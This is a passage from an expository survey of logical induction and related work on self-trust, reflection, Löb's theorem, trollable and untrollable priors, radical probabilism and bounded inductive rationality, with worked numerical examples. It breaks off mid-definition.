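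For an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1, the market's expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")].

Suppose that on day 10 the market assigns probability 0.3 to X being 0.9 and probability 0.7 to X being 0.4. The claims that X is above 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then cost a dollar each. The claims that it is above 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 cost 30 cents each, and the claim that it is above 0.9 costs nothing. The ten prices add up to 5.50 dollars, and dividing by ten gives an expectation of 0.55. This is the same as the usual weighted average, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4.

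The usual average can go wrong if the market's prices don't yet reflect that X has only one value. The prices might give a probability of 0.8 to X being 0.9 and also 0.8 to X being 0.4. The average would then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.04, although X can't be above 1. The formula always gives a result between 0 and 1.

Below, "≈" means that the difference between two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. For efficiently computable sequences, the expectation of the number that is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise is ≈ Pₙ(Aₙ). The market's expectations about its own current beliefs are also accurate in this sense:

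Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(Aₙ)") and Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)").

The quotation marks show that the market is given a description of the program that computes the number, not the number itself.

### Today's price as an average of later prices

Let m = f(n) be a day later than n, such as n + 1, 2n or 2^n. The theorems allow any such f that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). The first of them, called "expected future expectations", is

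Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)").

The market's expectation of a quantity today is about equal to what it expects its expectation to be on day m. The corresponding theorem for sentences is called "no expected net update":

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(Aₙ)").

Suppose that on day n the market assigns probability 0.3 to Aₙ having a price of 90 cents on a later day m, and 0.7 to a price of 40 cents. The expected price on day m is then 55 cents, and for large n the price on day n must also be about 55 cents.

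If Aₙ cost only 45 cents today, a trader could buy a share of it and sell, for 55 cents, a bundle of claims about its price on a later day m. The bundle consists of small fractions of a share in each of the claims "Pₘ(Aₙ) > 0", "Pₘ(Aₙ) > 1/n" and so on, as in the definition of expectation, and will pay approximately the price of Aₙ on day m. By introspection, the market's prices for these claims on day m will be close to what the claims pay, so the share and the bundle will then cost about the same. The trader can sell the share, buy back the bundle and keep about 10 cents, whatever the later price is and whether or not Aₙ is true. If such opportunities kept recurring, the trader could exploit the market.

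The proof in the 2016 paper uses the same two steps. Introspection shows that the two prices agree on day m, and preemptive learning shows that they already agree on day n.

Ordinary probability has a similar property. If a detective is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, she should already be convinced today. More generally, her probability today is the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence is. Her probability changes because of new observations, whereas the market's price may change because of new theorems or simply more computing time.

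### From no expected net update to self-trust

A reasoner can expect her later beliefs to be right on average in this sense without trusting them. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) describe a reasoner who is sure that by a later day she will have computed whether A is true, but who expects to "react insanely" to the answer. In the table, she gives A a probability of 0.5 today.

| | Probability today | Later price if she reacts sensibly | Later price if she reacts insanely |
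|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A is false | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected later price | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases the expected later price equals today's price, as the theorem requires. But the second reasoner should treat a high later price as proof that A is false.

A stronger theorem excludes this. Let w be a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the market's prices up to day m, according to an efficiently computable rule. The conditional form of no expected net update is

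Eₙ("Xₙ × w") ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) × w").

Here w selects the cases in which to compare X with its later expectation. Suppose X is 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 when the later price of A is high and 0 when it is low. For the second reasoner, the left side is 0, because A is never true when its later price is high. The right side is 0.5, because there is a 50 per cent chance that both factors are 1. A logical inductor can't keep having such beliefs about itself as n grows.

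In the earlier example, if w selects the case in which Aₙ later costs 90 cents, the right side is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The market must then assign a probability of about 0.27 to Aₙ being true and later costing 90 cents. Given a later price of 90 cents, the probability of Aₙ is 0.27/0.3 = 0.9. By the same calculation, it is 0.28/0.7 = 0.4 given a later price of 40 cents.

The market then also expects its later price to be more accurate. Today's price of 55 cents has an expected squared error of 0.55 × 0.45² + 0.45 × 0.55² = 0.2475. The later price has an expected squared error of 0.09 if it is 90 cents and 0.24 if it is 40 cents, an average of 0.195 when weighted by probability. The reasoner who expects to react insanely has an expected squared error of 0.25 today and 1 later.

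The theorem called "self-trust" covers the case in which one knows only that the later price will be above some level pₙ. The weight w is 0 if the price of Aₙ on day m is pₙ or less, rises in a straight line as the price increases from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and is 1 above that. Write [Aₙ] for the number that is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

Eₙ("[Aₙ] × w") ≳ pₙ × Eₙ("w"),

where "≳" means that if the left side is smaller, the shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ("w") gives the informal version: given that the later price of Aₙ will be above pₙ, its probability now is at least about pₙ. A market that prices a sentence at 10 cents today would give it a probability of at least about 95 per cent on the supposition that it will later cost more than 95 cents.

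Dividing by Eₙ("w") is safe only if Eₙ("w") doesn't shrink to zero. If the market assigns a probability of 0.001 to the later price exceeding 95 cents, an error of 0.0005 in the theorem's inequality becomes an error of 0.5 in the conditional probability. The theorem therefore implies little about later prices to which the market assigns smaller and smaller probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues call this type of self-trust "a subtle subject" that deserves a paper of its own.

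The gradual rise of w is also essential. Let Mₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if Mₙ costs less than 50 cents on the later day m. Given that it will cost 50 cents or more, Mₙ is false, so its probability should be 0, not 50 per cent. Someone who knows exactly what her later self will believe about such a sentence can judge its truth more accurately than her later self can.

With the gradual weight, the theorem is true even for Mₙ. Whenever Mₙ is true, its later price is below 50 cents and w is 0, so the left side of the inequality is always 0. The right side must therefore approach 0, which means that the market expects the later price of Mₙ to exceed 50 cents by no more than a tiny fraction of δₙ. A logical inductor gives Mₙ a probability near 0 on the supposition that its later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 50 per cent on the supposition that the price will be very nearly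 50 cents.

### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for people in 1984. His reflection principle requires that

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r.

Supposing that you will be 90 per cent sure of A next week, you should be 90 per cent sure of it now. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts how van Fraassen supported this principle with a Dutch book argument in which the bets take place at different times. Suppose your present probability for A, given that you will later be 90 per cent sure of it, is only 60 per cent. A bookmaker buys a share of A from you for 60 cents, and the deal is cancelled if you don't reach 90 per cent. If you do, he sells the share back to you for 90 cents. He also makes a small side bet that you will not reach 90 per cent, so he profits either way. The trader who buys a share on day n and sells it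 on day m makes money in much the same way.

Critics objected that people sometimes have good reason to distrust their later opinions. Van Fraassen (1995) wrote that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgment. Someone who plans to drink heavily tonight may expect to be 95 per cent sure at midnight that she can drive home safely, but that is no reason to be 95 per cent sure of it now. When van Fraassen defended a more general principle in 1995, he no longer relied on Dutch books.

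Others have limited the principle to suitable changes of belief. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argued that people should obey it only if they are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning, or favorable changes of belief in general. Both restrictions exclude the drinker's confidence at midnight.

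The self-trust theorem instead requires that the market be a logical inductor, which limits how often its later prices can be badly wrong. If a fault set all prices to 0 on every thousandth day forever, a trader could buy theorems for nothing on those days, so the market would not be a logical inductor. The theorem doesn't require the market to be certain of anything about its own methods, or to revise its prices by conditioning.

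However, a market can have a single bad day and still satisfy the definition. Suppose a line in the pricing program sets every price to 95 cents on day 1,000 only. On day 999, a sensible reasoner who had read the program would ignore the next day's prices. The self-trust theorem concerns only the limit, so it doesn't establish what the market does on day 999 or how a reasoner should deal with a lapse she foresees. It shows that a reasoner whose serious lapses eventually stop can come to trust herself.

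### Deference without checking the grounds

Self-trust concerns the later price, not the reasons for it. A price above 95 cents might come from a nearly complete proof, a long record of success on similar sentences, or a well-funded trader that has been lucky. If the only information available is that the later price will be above 95 cents, the theorem requires about the same confidence in the sentence in all these cases.

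The conditional theorem allows some distinctions between prices, because its weights may depend on the whole history of prices up to day m. For example, w could select cases in which the price of a sentence has doubled within ten days. If such prices were usually too high, the market would have to learn to correct them by day m, and on day n it expects it will have done so. But a flaw in the reasons for a price matters here only if it produces a pattern in the prices that an efficient program can use. None of the theorems requires the market to look for or check the argument behind a price.

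The market's present and future prices can agree and both be unreasonable, which is most noticeable for independent sentences. Given that the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" will later be above 60 cents, the market should now give the sentence a probability of at least about 60 per cent. But Peano arithmetic never proves or refutes this sentence, so the deductive process will never show whether 60 cents was too high or too low.

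### What Löb's theorem forbids

A consistent theory of the usual kind cannot have a similar kind of trust in its own proofs. It would have to prove, for every sentence A, "if this theory proves A, then A is true". For A = "0 = 1", this would amount to proving the theory's own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the problem isn't limited to contradictions. If a theory T proves "if T proves A, then A", it must already prove A. This follows from Gödel's theorem:

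1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A". Add "not A" to the axioms of T.
2. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove A.
3. T fails to prove A exactly when T together with "not A" is consistent. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. So "not A" contradicts T, which means that T proves A.

For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it proves the conjecture itself. Mathematicians who accept the axioms take for granted that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

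A logical inductor avoids the obstacle by trusting itself in a weaker sense. It gives a sentence a probability of at least about 95 per cent, conditional on the sentence's later price exceeding 95 cents, but it doesn't treat a high price as a guarantee of truth. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the self-trust theorem from outside the market, so the market's own theory doesn't have to prove it. The theorem also concerns the price on a particular later day, which a program can calculate, whereas "T proves A" means that a proof exists, however long it takes to find.

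### Trust in the final prices

It is harder to extend self-trust to the price at which a sentence finally settles, which no program can compute in general. On 20 September 2016, Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic could have two properties for every sentence A. Writing P∞(A) for the final price, they are:

- Peano arithmetic proves that P∞(A) exists and is between 0 and 1.
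- Pₙ(A) ≈ Eₙ("P∞(A)").

The proof that prices settle assumes that the deductive process never contradicts itself. Peano arithmetic can't prove this about its own theorems, so it can't use that proof to show that the final prices exist. Garrabrant considers adding a rule that sets all prices to 0 forever if a contradiction ever appears. The market never applies the rule, since Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the rule lets Peano arithmetic prove that the final prices exist. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the original proof works, and if it isn't, every final price is 0.

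This market lacks the second property. The price of a tautology such as "0 = 0 or not 0 = 0" approaches a dollar. Peano arithmetic proves that the tautology's final price is a dollar if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The market's expectation of the final price therefore approaches its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which stays below 1 because the consistency statement is independent of Peano arithmetic. If that probability settles at 80 per cent, the market will price the tautology at nearly a dollar but expect a final price of only 80 cents, because it will always give a 20 per cent chance to a fall to 0 that never happens.

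Garrabrant suggested trying a deductive process that accepts a sentence only if it is compatible, under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with everything accepted before. This resembles Demski's random theories. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the market is a logical inductor over some consistent set of sentences, but not that those sentences are its own theorems.

An anonymous commenter worked out a similar construction, in which the process continues with compatible sentences after any contradiction. The commenter assumed that, for any margin, Peano arithmetic could prove that the price is within that margin of its final value on all but a particular finite set of days, but later marked this assumption as false and wrote that the construction seemed to be broken. The problem is that a theory can prove that a price settles without being able to prove, for any particular day, that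 it has settled by then.

The same commenter argued that this problem doesn't affect trust in prices on later days that can be calculated. For any later day m = f(n) of the kind used in the earlier theorems,

Eₙ("Pₘ(A)", given that Peano arithmetic is consistent) ≈ Pₙ(A).

If this is right, the assumption that the axioms are consistent makes no difference in the long run to the market's expectation of its price tomorrow or on day 2^n. It matters only for the market's expectations of its final prices. Garrabrant also asked whether some simple addition to the definition of a logical inductor would guarantee reasonable beliefs about the final prices, and whether a version of the self-trust theorem could hold for them.

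## 2016 to 2020: revision that is not conditioning on evidence

A logical inductor computes each day's prices from scratch, by searching for prices at which its traders gain almost nothing. A Bayesian would instead start from a prior, an assignment of probabilities chosen before any theorem arrives, and condition on each theorem as it appears. Conditioning is attractive because it determines exactly how much each theorem should change each belief, and because the order of the theorems does not matter. Conditioning on S and then on T gives the same result as conditioning on "S and T".

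No program can compute a prior that is coherent with arithmetic, because such a prior would have to give every theorem probability 1. But a program can compute a propositionally coherent prior, which only has to satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not". By May 2016, a few months before the logical induction paper appeared, Abram Demski had shown that a reasoner who starts from such a prior has a serious weakness.

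### Moving a belief with true theorems

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) describes a mathematician who conditions on every theorem she sees, and a "troll" who chooses which theorems to show her. Although the troll never shows her anything false, he can make her almost certain that a sentence x is false, then almost certain that it is true, and so on. The simplest version of the proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that her prior P is computable and propositionally coherent, and that it gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 0.

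Suppose that P(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The troll proceeds as follows:

1. He finds a theorem y for which P(y given x) is at most 1/2. There must be one. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these probabilities, and no program can do that.
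2. He shows her "x implies y", which is a theorem because y is one. Conditioning on it removes only the case in which x is true and y is false. The new odds of x are therefore

P(x and y) / P(not x) = P(y given x) × P(x) / P(not x),

which is at most half the old odds.

3. Her new probabilities still satisfy all the assumptions, so he looks for another such theorem and halves the odds again.

To raise the probability of x, he does the same to "not x", showing her theorems of the form "not x implies y".

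For example, suppose her probabilities are:

| | y true | y false |
|---|---|---|
| x true | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| x false | 0.2 | 0.3 |

She starts with a probability of 50 per cent for x. Learning "x implies y" rules out the case where x is true and y is false, which had a probability of 0.3. That leaves x with 0.2 out of 0.7, or about 29 per cent. Her probability falls because the troll has told her less than he knows; if he had shown her y itself, he would have ruled out both cases where y is false, and x would have stayed at 50 per cent. Halving even odds ten times gives 1 to 1,024, a probability below 0.1 per cent. Doubling those odds twenty times then raises the probability above 99.9 per cent.

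The troll can show her y later. This undoes that particular step, but he can always find another theorem to use. Demski proved that a troll can insert further theorems into any sequence of theorems a reasoner of this kind is going to see, so that her probability for some sentence keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Her probability can swing like this forever only if the sentence is independent, but the troll can also mislead her about a provable sentence, as badly as he likes, until he shows her the proof.

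Demski had hoped to avoid such problems by having his reasoner condition on "x is provable" rather than on x. Her prior included the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. He wanted her to respond to a proof in a way she would have endorsed before seeing it. His main theorem shows that a troll can manipulate this reasoner too, by halving the odds of "x is provable". Both proofs rely on the idea that every sentence has consequences that a computable prior fails to anticipate, and that learning of them counts against the sentence. Demski's real-life example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may come to doubt the axiom.

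Demski was mainly concerned that a reasoner choosing what to prove next might mislead herself, even without a troll, by looking at proofs in an unfortunate order. A commenter suggested that a theorem prover which always followed "x implies y" with "not x implies y" would keep the belief within a certain range, and asked what conditions on the prover would make that range narrow. Demski also considered whether a troll might need more computing power than his victim. If so, a reasoner could protect herself by spending more time on her probabilities than on finding proofs, but he thought a theorem to this effect was unlikely.

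Someone at MIRI diagnosed the problem differently, saying that the reasoner ignores how the troll selects his theorems. If somebody hands you balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the colors in the pit depends on whether he picks them at random. A mathematician who expected to see mostly evidence against x would have no reason to lower her probability of x when she saw such evidence. In 2016 Demski did not know how to model this well.

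A logical inductor's prices converge for every deductive process, including one arranged by a troll, as long as a program can carry out the troll's scheme. They converge because a trader could profit from endless price swings without knowing what causes them, so the inductor doesn't need to model the troll. Together, the two results imply that no method of conditioning a single prior of this kind on proved theorems can produce a logical inductor for every deductive process.

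### Eisenstat's lottery of sentences

Sam Eisenstat later found a computable prior that no troll can manipulate in this way, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The prior uses Demski's 2012 method of generating random theories, which draws sentences at random and gives every sentence some chance of being drawn. Eisenstat's version skips a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can always check. A sentence's probability is still its chance of appearing on the resulting infinite list.

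Eisenstat treated the list as the order in which facts are revealed to the reasoner. When S arrives as the nth theorem, she conditions on "the nth sentence on the list is S", which is more specific than S. Her evidence then includes how the theorem was selected, as it should in the ball pit example, although she assumes that the selection was random.

Suppose that x has a 10 per cent chance in each draw, and so does "not x". However many theorems of the form "x implies y" the troll announces, x still has at least a 10 per cent chance of being drawn next, unless those theorems already refute it. Once drawn, x stays on the list. Until x is settled, her probability for it therefore can't fall below 10 per cent or, by the same reasoning about "not x", rise above 90 per cent. The first mathematician's probability fell below 0.1 per cent after ten halvings. In general, if μ(x) is the chance of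 drawing x in the first draw, the second mathematician's probability for an unsettled x lies between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x).

These limits are loose for most sentences. A long sentence may have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being drawn, so its probability could still swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Eisenstat therefore also had to prove convergence. A commenter's version of a key step can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose x has a 1 per cent chance of being drawn, and a finite set of sentences that includes x has a combined chance of 99.99 per cent. In any draw, x is then at least a hundred times as likely as all the sentences outside the set combined. With a probability of about 99 per cent, sentences in the set will settle x before any outside sentence is drawn.

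A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so from some day on, new theorems rule out no more of them. After that, the probability of x can change by no more than about two percentage points. A larger set gives a smaller margin, so the probability converges. The limit depends only on which sentences are announced, not on their order. If the announcements include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting probabilities form a coherent assignment.

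The drawback of this stability is that the reasoner learns very little from patterns. Earlier theorems affect later draws only by excluding some sentences. Suppose the lottery never favors a basic sentence over its negation, either alone or inside longer sentences, and the first million theorems are that a program outputs 0 on each input from 1 to a million. If each such claim is a basic sentence, the claim that the program outputs 0 on the next input still has a probability of exactly 50 per cent. Under the same lottery, each of the ten possible values of a remote digit of pi also starts at 50 per cent, so the ten probabilities add up to 500 per cent until theorems that connect them arrive. A logical inductor learns the pattern in the program's outputs by provability induction, and also learns to make the prices of the ten digit claims add up to about a dollar.

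Eisenstat's reasoner is also certain that, for every x, the world will eventually announce either x or "not x". If the announcements are theorems of Peano arithmetic, this is false for every independent sentence, since Peano arithmetic proves neither the sentence nor its negation. By 2020 Demski thought this prior was rather stupid, and suspected that any other prior that avoided trolling would be either equally stupid or impossible to compute. Nobody had proved this, so a better Bayesian method remained possible.

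### Learning something without becoming certain of it

Meanwhile, Demski had come to see the trouble with conditioning as part of a more general problem. The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that there is "no probability without certainty", meaning that people should revise probabilities only by conditioning on evidence they have become certain of. Richard Jeffrey had opposed this view since his 1957 doctoral dissertation, as Skyrms recounts in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006). Jeffrey called his own position radical probabilism and wrote that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots", a line Huttegger uses as an epigraph in *Radical Probabilism* (2017).

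Suppose you see a piece of cloth in dim light and become 80 per cent confident that it is red. A Bayesian of Lewis's kind would look for something you learned for certain, perhaps a description of how the cloth looked. But you may be unable to give a description that would account for 80 per cent rather than 70. Jeffrey's rule starts from the 80 per cent itself. If c is the new probability of A, then the new probability of any other statement B is

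c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A).

Let A be "the cloth is red" and B be "the cloth matches the curtains". Suppose A had a probability of 50 per cent before you looked, and B has a probability of 90 per cent if the cloth is red and 20 per cent if it isn't.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red and matches | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Red, doesn't match | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Not red, but matches | 0.10 | 0.04 |
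| Not red, doesn't match | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The probability of a match rises from 55 to 76 per cent, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2. If you had become certain that the cloth was red, c would be 1, and the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning and give 90 per cent.

Jeffrey's rule is valid when the experience doesn't change the probabilities given A or those given "not A". Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, illustrate this with three trials of a new surgical procedure. Suppose you consider sequences with the same number of successes equally probable, and you give exactly one success a probability of 3/8. Each of the three sequences with one success then has a probability of 1/8. If you raise the probability of exactly one success to 0.6, each of those sequences should get 0.2. But if you raised it because of a rumor that the last operation succeeded, the three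 sequences should no longer be equally probable, and the rule would give the wrong answer.

The result of Jeffrey updates can also depend on their order. Suppose there is a 40 per cent probability that A and B are both true, 40 per cent that both are false, 10 per cent that only A is true, and 10 per cent that only B is true. Each statement then starts at 50 per cent. Raising B to 60 per cent raises A to 56. Then raising A to 60 per cent brings B to about 62. In the opposite order, A ends at about 62 per cent and B at 60. Jeffrey considered this a defect. One remedy is to record the strength of each piece of evidence instead of the resulting probability. If each piece favors its statement by 3 to 2, multiplying by these ratios raises both statements to about 66 per cent in either order.

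Jeffrey did not think that every rational change had to follow either rule. Someone who thinks longer about a problem may also revise her view of what one statement implies about another, so that no probability stays fixed. In 2020 Demski argued that logical uncertainty is the reason this permissive view matters, although Jeffrey seems to have reached it without considering the subject. A reasoner might use a quick heuristic to judge that a number is very probably prime, and then have to adjust her other beliefs even though she has proved nothing. Even if a program determines all her updates, she can't in general predict them without finishing the computation first.

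### What the bookmaker must know

The betting argument for conditioning works like van Fraassen's argument for reflection, with a piece of evidence E in place of the later probability. If your probability for X given E is 60 per cent, but you would raise your probability for X to 70 per cent on learning E, a bookmaker can buy a share in X from you for 60 cents, conditional on E, and sell it back to you for 70 cents once you learn E.

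He can do this only if he knows that you will end up above 60 per cent. If your probability might as easily fall to 50, he can't tell in advance whether to buy or sell. Demski concludes that the argument shows only that a person who knows how she will update should plan to update by conditioning. The argument also assumes that you will become certain of E or of its negation and learn nothing else that matters. Skyrms points out that without this assumption there is no argument for conditioning on E.

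Jeffrey's rule has its own betting argument, with a similar premise. Suppose you see the cloth in dim light tomorrow and in daylight the day after, and learn only about its color each time. In daylight you will price "matches" at 90 cents if the cloth is red and at 20 cents if it isn't. Suppose that tomorrow you price "red" at 80 cents, as before, but "matches" at 90 cents instead of 76. The bookmaker sells you a share of "matches" for 90 cents and buys 0.7 of a share of "red" from you for 56 cents, which leaves him with 34 cents.

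If the cloth turns out to be red, he buys back "matches" for 90 cents and gets 70 for his part of a share. If it isn't red, he buys back "matches" for 20 cents and gets nothing. Both cases cost him 20 cents, so he keeps 14 cents, the amount by which you overpriced "matches". But if you also learned something about the cloth's pattern from the glimpse in dim light, 90 cents might be a reasonable price and the argument would fail.

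### Drift and convergence

Even without conditioning, some sequences of beliefs are unacceptable. Skyrms starts with an ordinary market before introducing probabilities. Suppose an apple costs 1 dollar today and an orange costs 3, while tomorrow an orange will cost 1 dollar and an apple either 1 or 2. You can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, spend 2 of the 3 dollars on two apples, and keep the third. Tomorrow the apples will sell for at least 2 dollars, and the orange you owe will cost 1. To prevent such guaranteed profits, today's prices must be a weighted combination of tomorrow's possible prices.

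For beliefs, this means that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's, as in the "no expected net update" property of logical inductors. Skyrms's derivation doesn't assume any particular way of revising beliefs, but it does assume that the truth about everything eventually comes out and all bets are settled, "perhaps on Judgment Day". No proof or refutation ever settles a bet on an independent sentence. The logical induction criterion avoids this assumption by valuing shares in all plausible worlds, but its version of the condition holds only approximately and in the limit.

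A sequence of probabilities without predictable drift is a martingale, and a standard theorem implies that such a sequence converges with probability 1. The usual proof needs countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up. A betting argument for this rule needs infinitely many bets, which Bruno de Finetti would not have accepted. Skyrms, citing Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002), reports that a version of the result still holds if a reasoner makes only finitely many bets at each time. This version uses a condition on her probabilities that is weaker than countable additivity but stronger than ordinary additivity. Neither version requires her to revise by conditioning on evidence.

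"With probability 1" here means by the reasoner's own probabilities, so the theorem's guarantee can fail if they are wrong. Demski gives the example of a Bayesian who is certain that a coin lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time, and considers both equally likely. She is also certain that her beliefs will converge, because under either hypothesis the tosses would eventually favor the true one. But the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds of the two-thirds hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin this difference returns to zero infinitely often. Each time, her probability returns to 50 per cent and then moves to 33 or 67 with the next toss, so it never converges, which is the same result that the troll produces deliberately.

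Demski concludes that a rational reasoner in this position should notice the pattern and make smaller changes to her beliefs. The convergence theorem for logical inductors is stronger than the martingale theorem in this respect, because it doesn't depend on which hypotheses the market allows.

One commenter asked how much the coin example matters, since it requires the two hypotheses to be exactly equally wrong. If the true frequency of heads were 0.500001, her beliefs would converge, although a rough calculation suggests that the drift would take hundreds of billions of tosses to outweigh the random swings. Demski replied that he was more worried about mathematics, where a conditioning reasoner's beliefs would keep moving up and down by noticeable amounts in response to ordinary theorems, even though nobody had selected them to mislead her. He offered no calculation for this case.

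Another commenter asked which bookmakers count. If a probability swings endlessly, a bookmaker can profit by buying when it is low and waiting for it to rise. A traditional Dutch book requires a profit that is certain from the start, but this bookmaker doesn't know that the probability will rise and may be left with a losing bet. Demski agreed that the traditional rules exclude this argument for convergence. He referred instead to Zabell's proof, adding that he had not tried to understand its details. Logical induction allows such a bookmaker because its traders may risk a limited loss.

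### Is every change conditioning after all?

Several readers thought that a more careful Bayesian could handle Jeffrey's cases. Suppose a neighbor calls to say that your burglar alarm went off. You aren't certain about the alarm, but you are certain that she called, so you can condition on the call and use your opinion of her reliability to work out how likely it is that the alarm went off. One reader argued that a machine can do the same with a camera. A message eventually reaches the part of the machine that revises its beliefs, and that part can treat its arrival as certain. Demski answered that the machine would then have to model everything that might distort the message. Jeffrey had denied that there is a clear boundary between signal and observation, but Demski conceded that Jeffrey had not shown how to build a reasoner without one.

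Almost any change of belief can be described as conditioning by inventing evidence of the right strength. Skyrms makes the related point that if a reasoner has probabilities about her own later probabilities, coherence requires her to revise by conditioning on what those turn out to be. But this doesn't help her work out what they should be.

Demski's main reply concerns the same difficulty in a logical inductor, whose market sets new prices by searching for a fixed point, where all the traders' demands balance. There may be several such points, and the search settles on one. Nobody can identify the corresponding "evidence" until the search has ended, so one would have to calculate it from the new prices. This seems to be the clearest difference from conditioning, in which a reasoner calculates her new beliefs from the evidence.

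A commenter also suggested keeping conditioning but adding the hypothesis that none of the other hypotheses is right. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, then heads 25 times. A reasoner who assumes independent tosses could test whether each result depends on the one before, and after about 30 tosses the test would give her reason to doubt the assumption. The commenter admitted that this works only if the assumption is explicit and comes with a clear test. Demski considered it a useful addition to conditioning but agreed that it doesn't cover radical probabilism in general. In a logical inductor, a trader can bet against a faulty pattern in the prices without any such hypothesis, although it still has to bet on sentences in the existing language.

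If almost any single change is permissible, it is less clear what makes one change better than another. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006), by Lyle Zynda, defends Jeffrey against the charge that he can't consistently treat probabilities as subjective and some of them as better than others. Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts the results of a good process of reasoning, but not whatever she happens to believe next. For example, she would not defer to the beliefs she would have after taking a pill that scrambled them. When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski replied that it doesn't, and that he was describing what he saw as their sensible interpretation.

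In the introduction to the series of posts *Implications of Logical Induction*, Demski likewise describes its questioning of basic principles of probability as more speculative than its explanations of the theory. The trolling theorems, the convergence of Eisenstat's prior and the self-trust of logical inductors have all been proved. Demski's view of logical induction as a detailed version of Jeffrey's philosophy is an interpretation, and so is his distinction between good and corrupted reasoning. The self-trust theorem applies to the market as a mathematical object, not to the future output of a computer running it, which a hardware fault could change. Demski also saw no reason why one logical inductor should trust another about undecidable sentences, even if the other had been running for much longer.

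## 2017 to 2026: scarce computation and revision by argument

Every day, the 2016 algorithm runs all the traders that have joined its pool so far, whatever they are working on. It has no mechanism for giving one conjecture an extra hour of computing while another waits. When one of its prices falls by 15 cents, the only explanation is the combined demand of all the traders, which nobody can check line by line like a proof. A research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), adds that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

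### A market that runs

Alex Flint's *Logical induction in Python* is a working implementation of the 2016 algorithm, written for simplicity over efficiency. At each update, the user supplies a statement to accept as true and one new trader, and the program returns a list of prices. Its example performs two updates and prints prices for three sentences about the color of the sky and the shape of the world.

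After the first update, "the sky is blue" costs a dollar and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing. After the second, "the sky is blue" costs nothing and the other sentence costs a dollar. The first pair of prices breaks the rules of probability as badly as possible, because "the sky is blue" implies the other sentence and so cannot be more probable. A logical inductor may make such mistakes on any finite number of days, so the example shows that the steps can be carried out but gives no evidence of learning.

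The user has to supply the traders because the interesting ones would appear much too far down a full list of programs. The program also has the same slow price search as the original.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces betting on sentences with choosing among options. In each round, an agent picks one option from a finite set and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

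One example is a choice between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The only guidance in standard decision theory is to compute the digit and take it if it is a 1, which nobody can do. If the digit is unpredictable in practice, it is worth 0.5 on average, so the sensible choice is to take the 0.6.

Besides choosing, the agent estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis does the same two things: in each round it recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to deal with a whole class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

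- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason to ignore it. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the hypothesis must do badly on those tests.

The hypothesis's record measures how well it does:

record = the sum, over all tests so far, of (reward received − reward promised).

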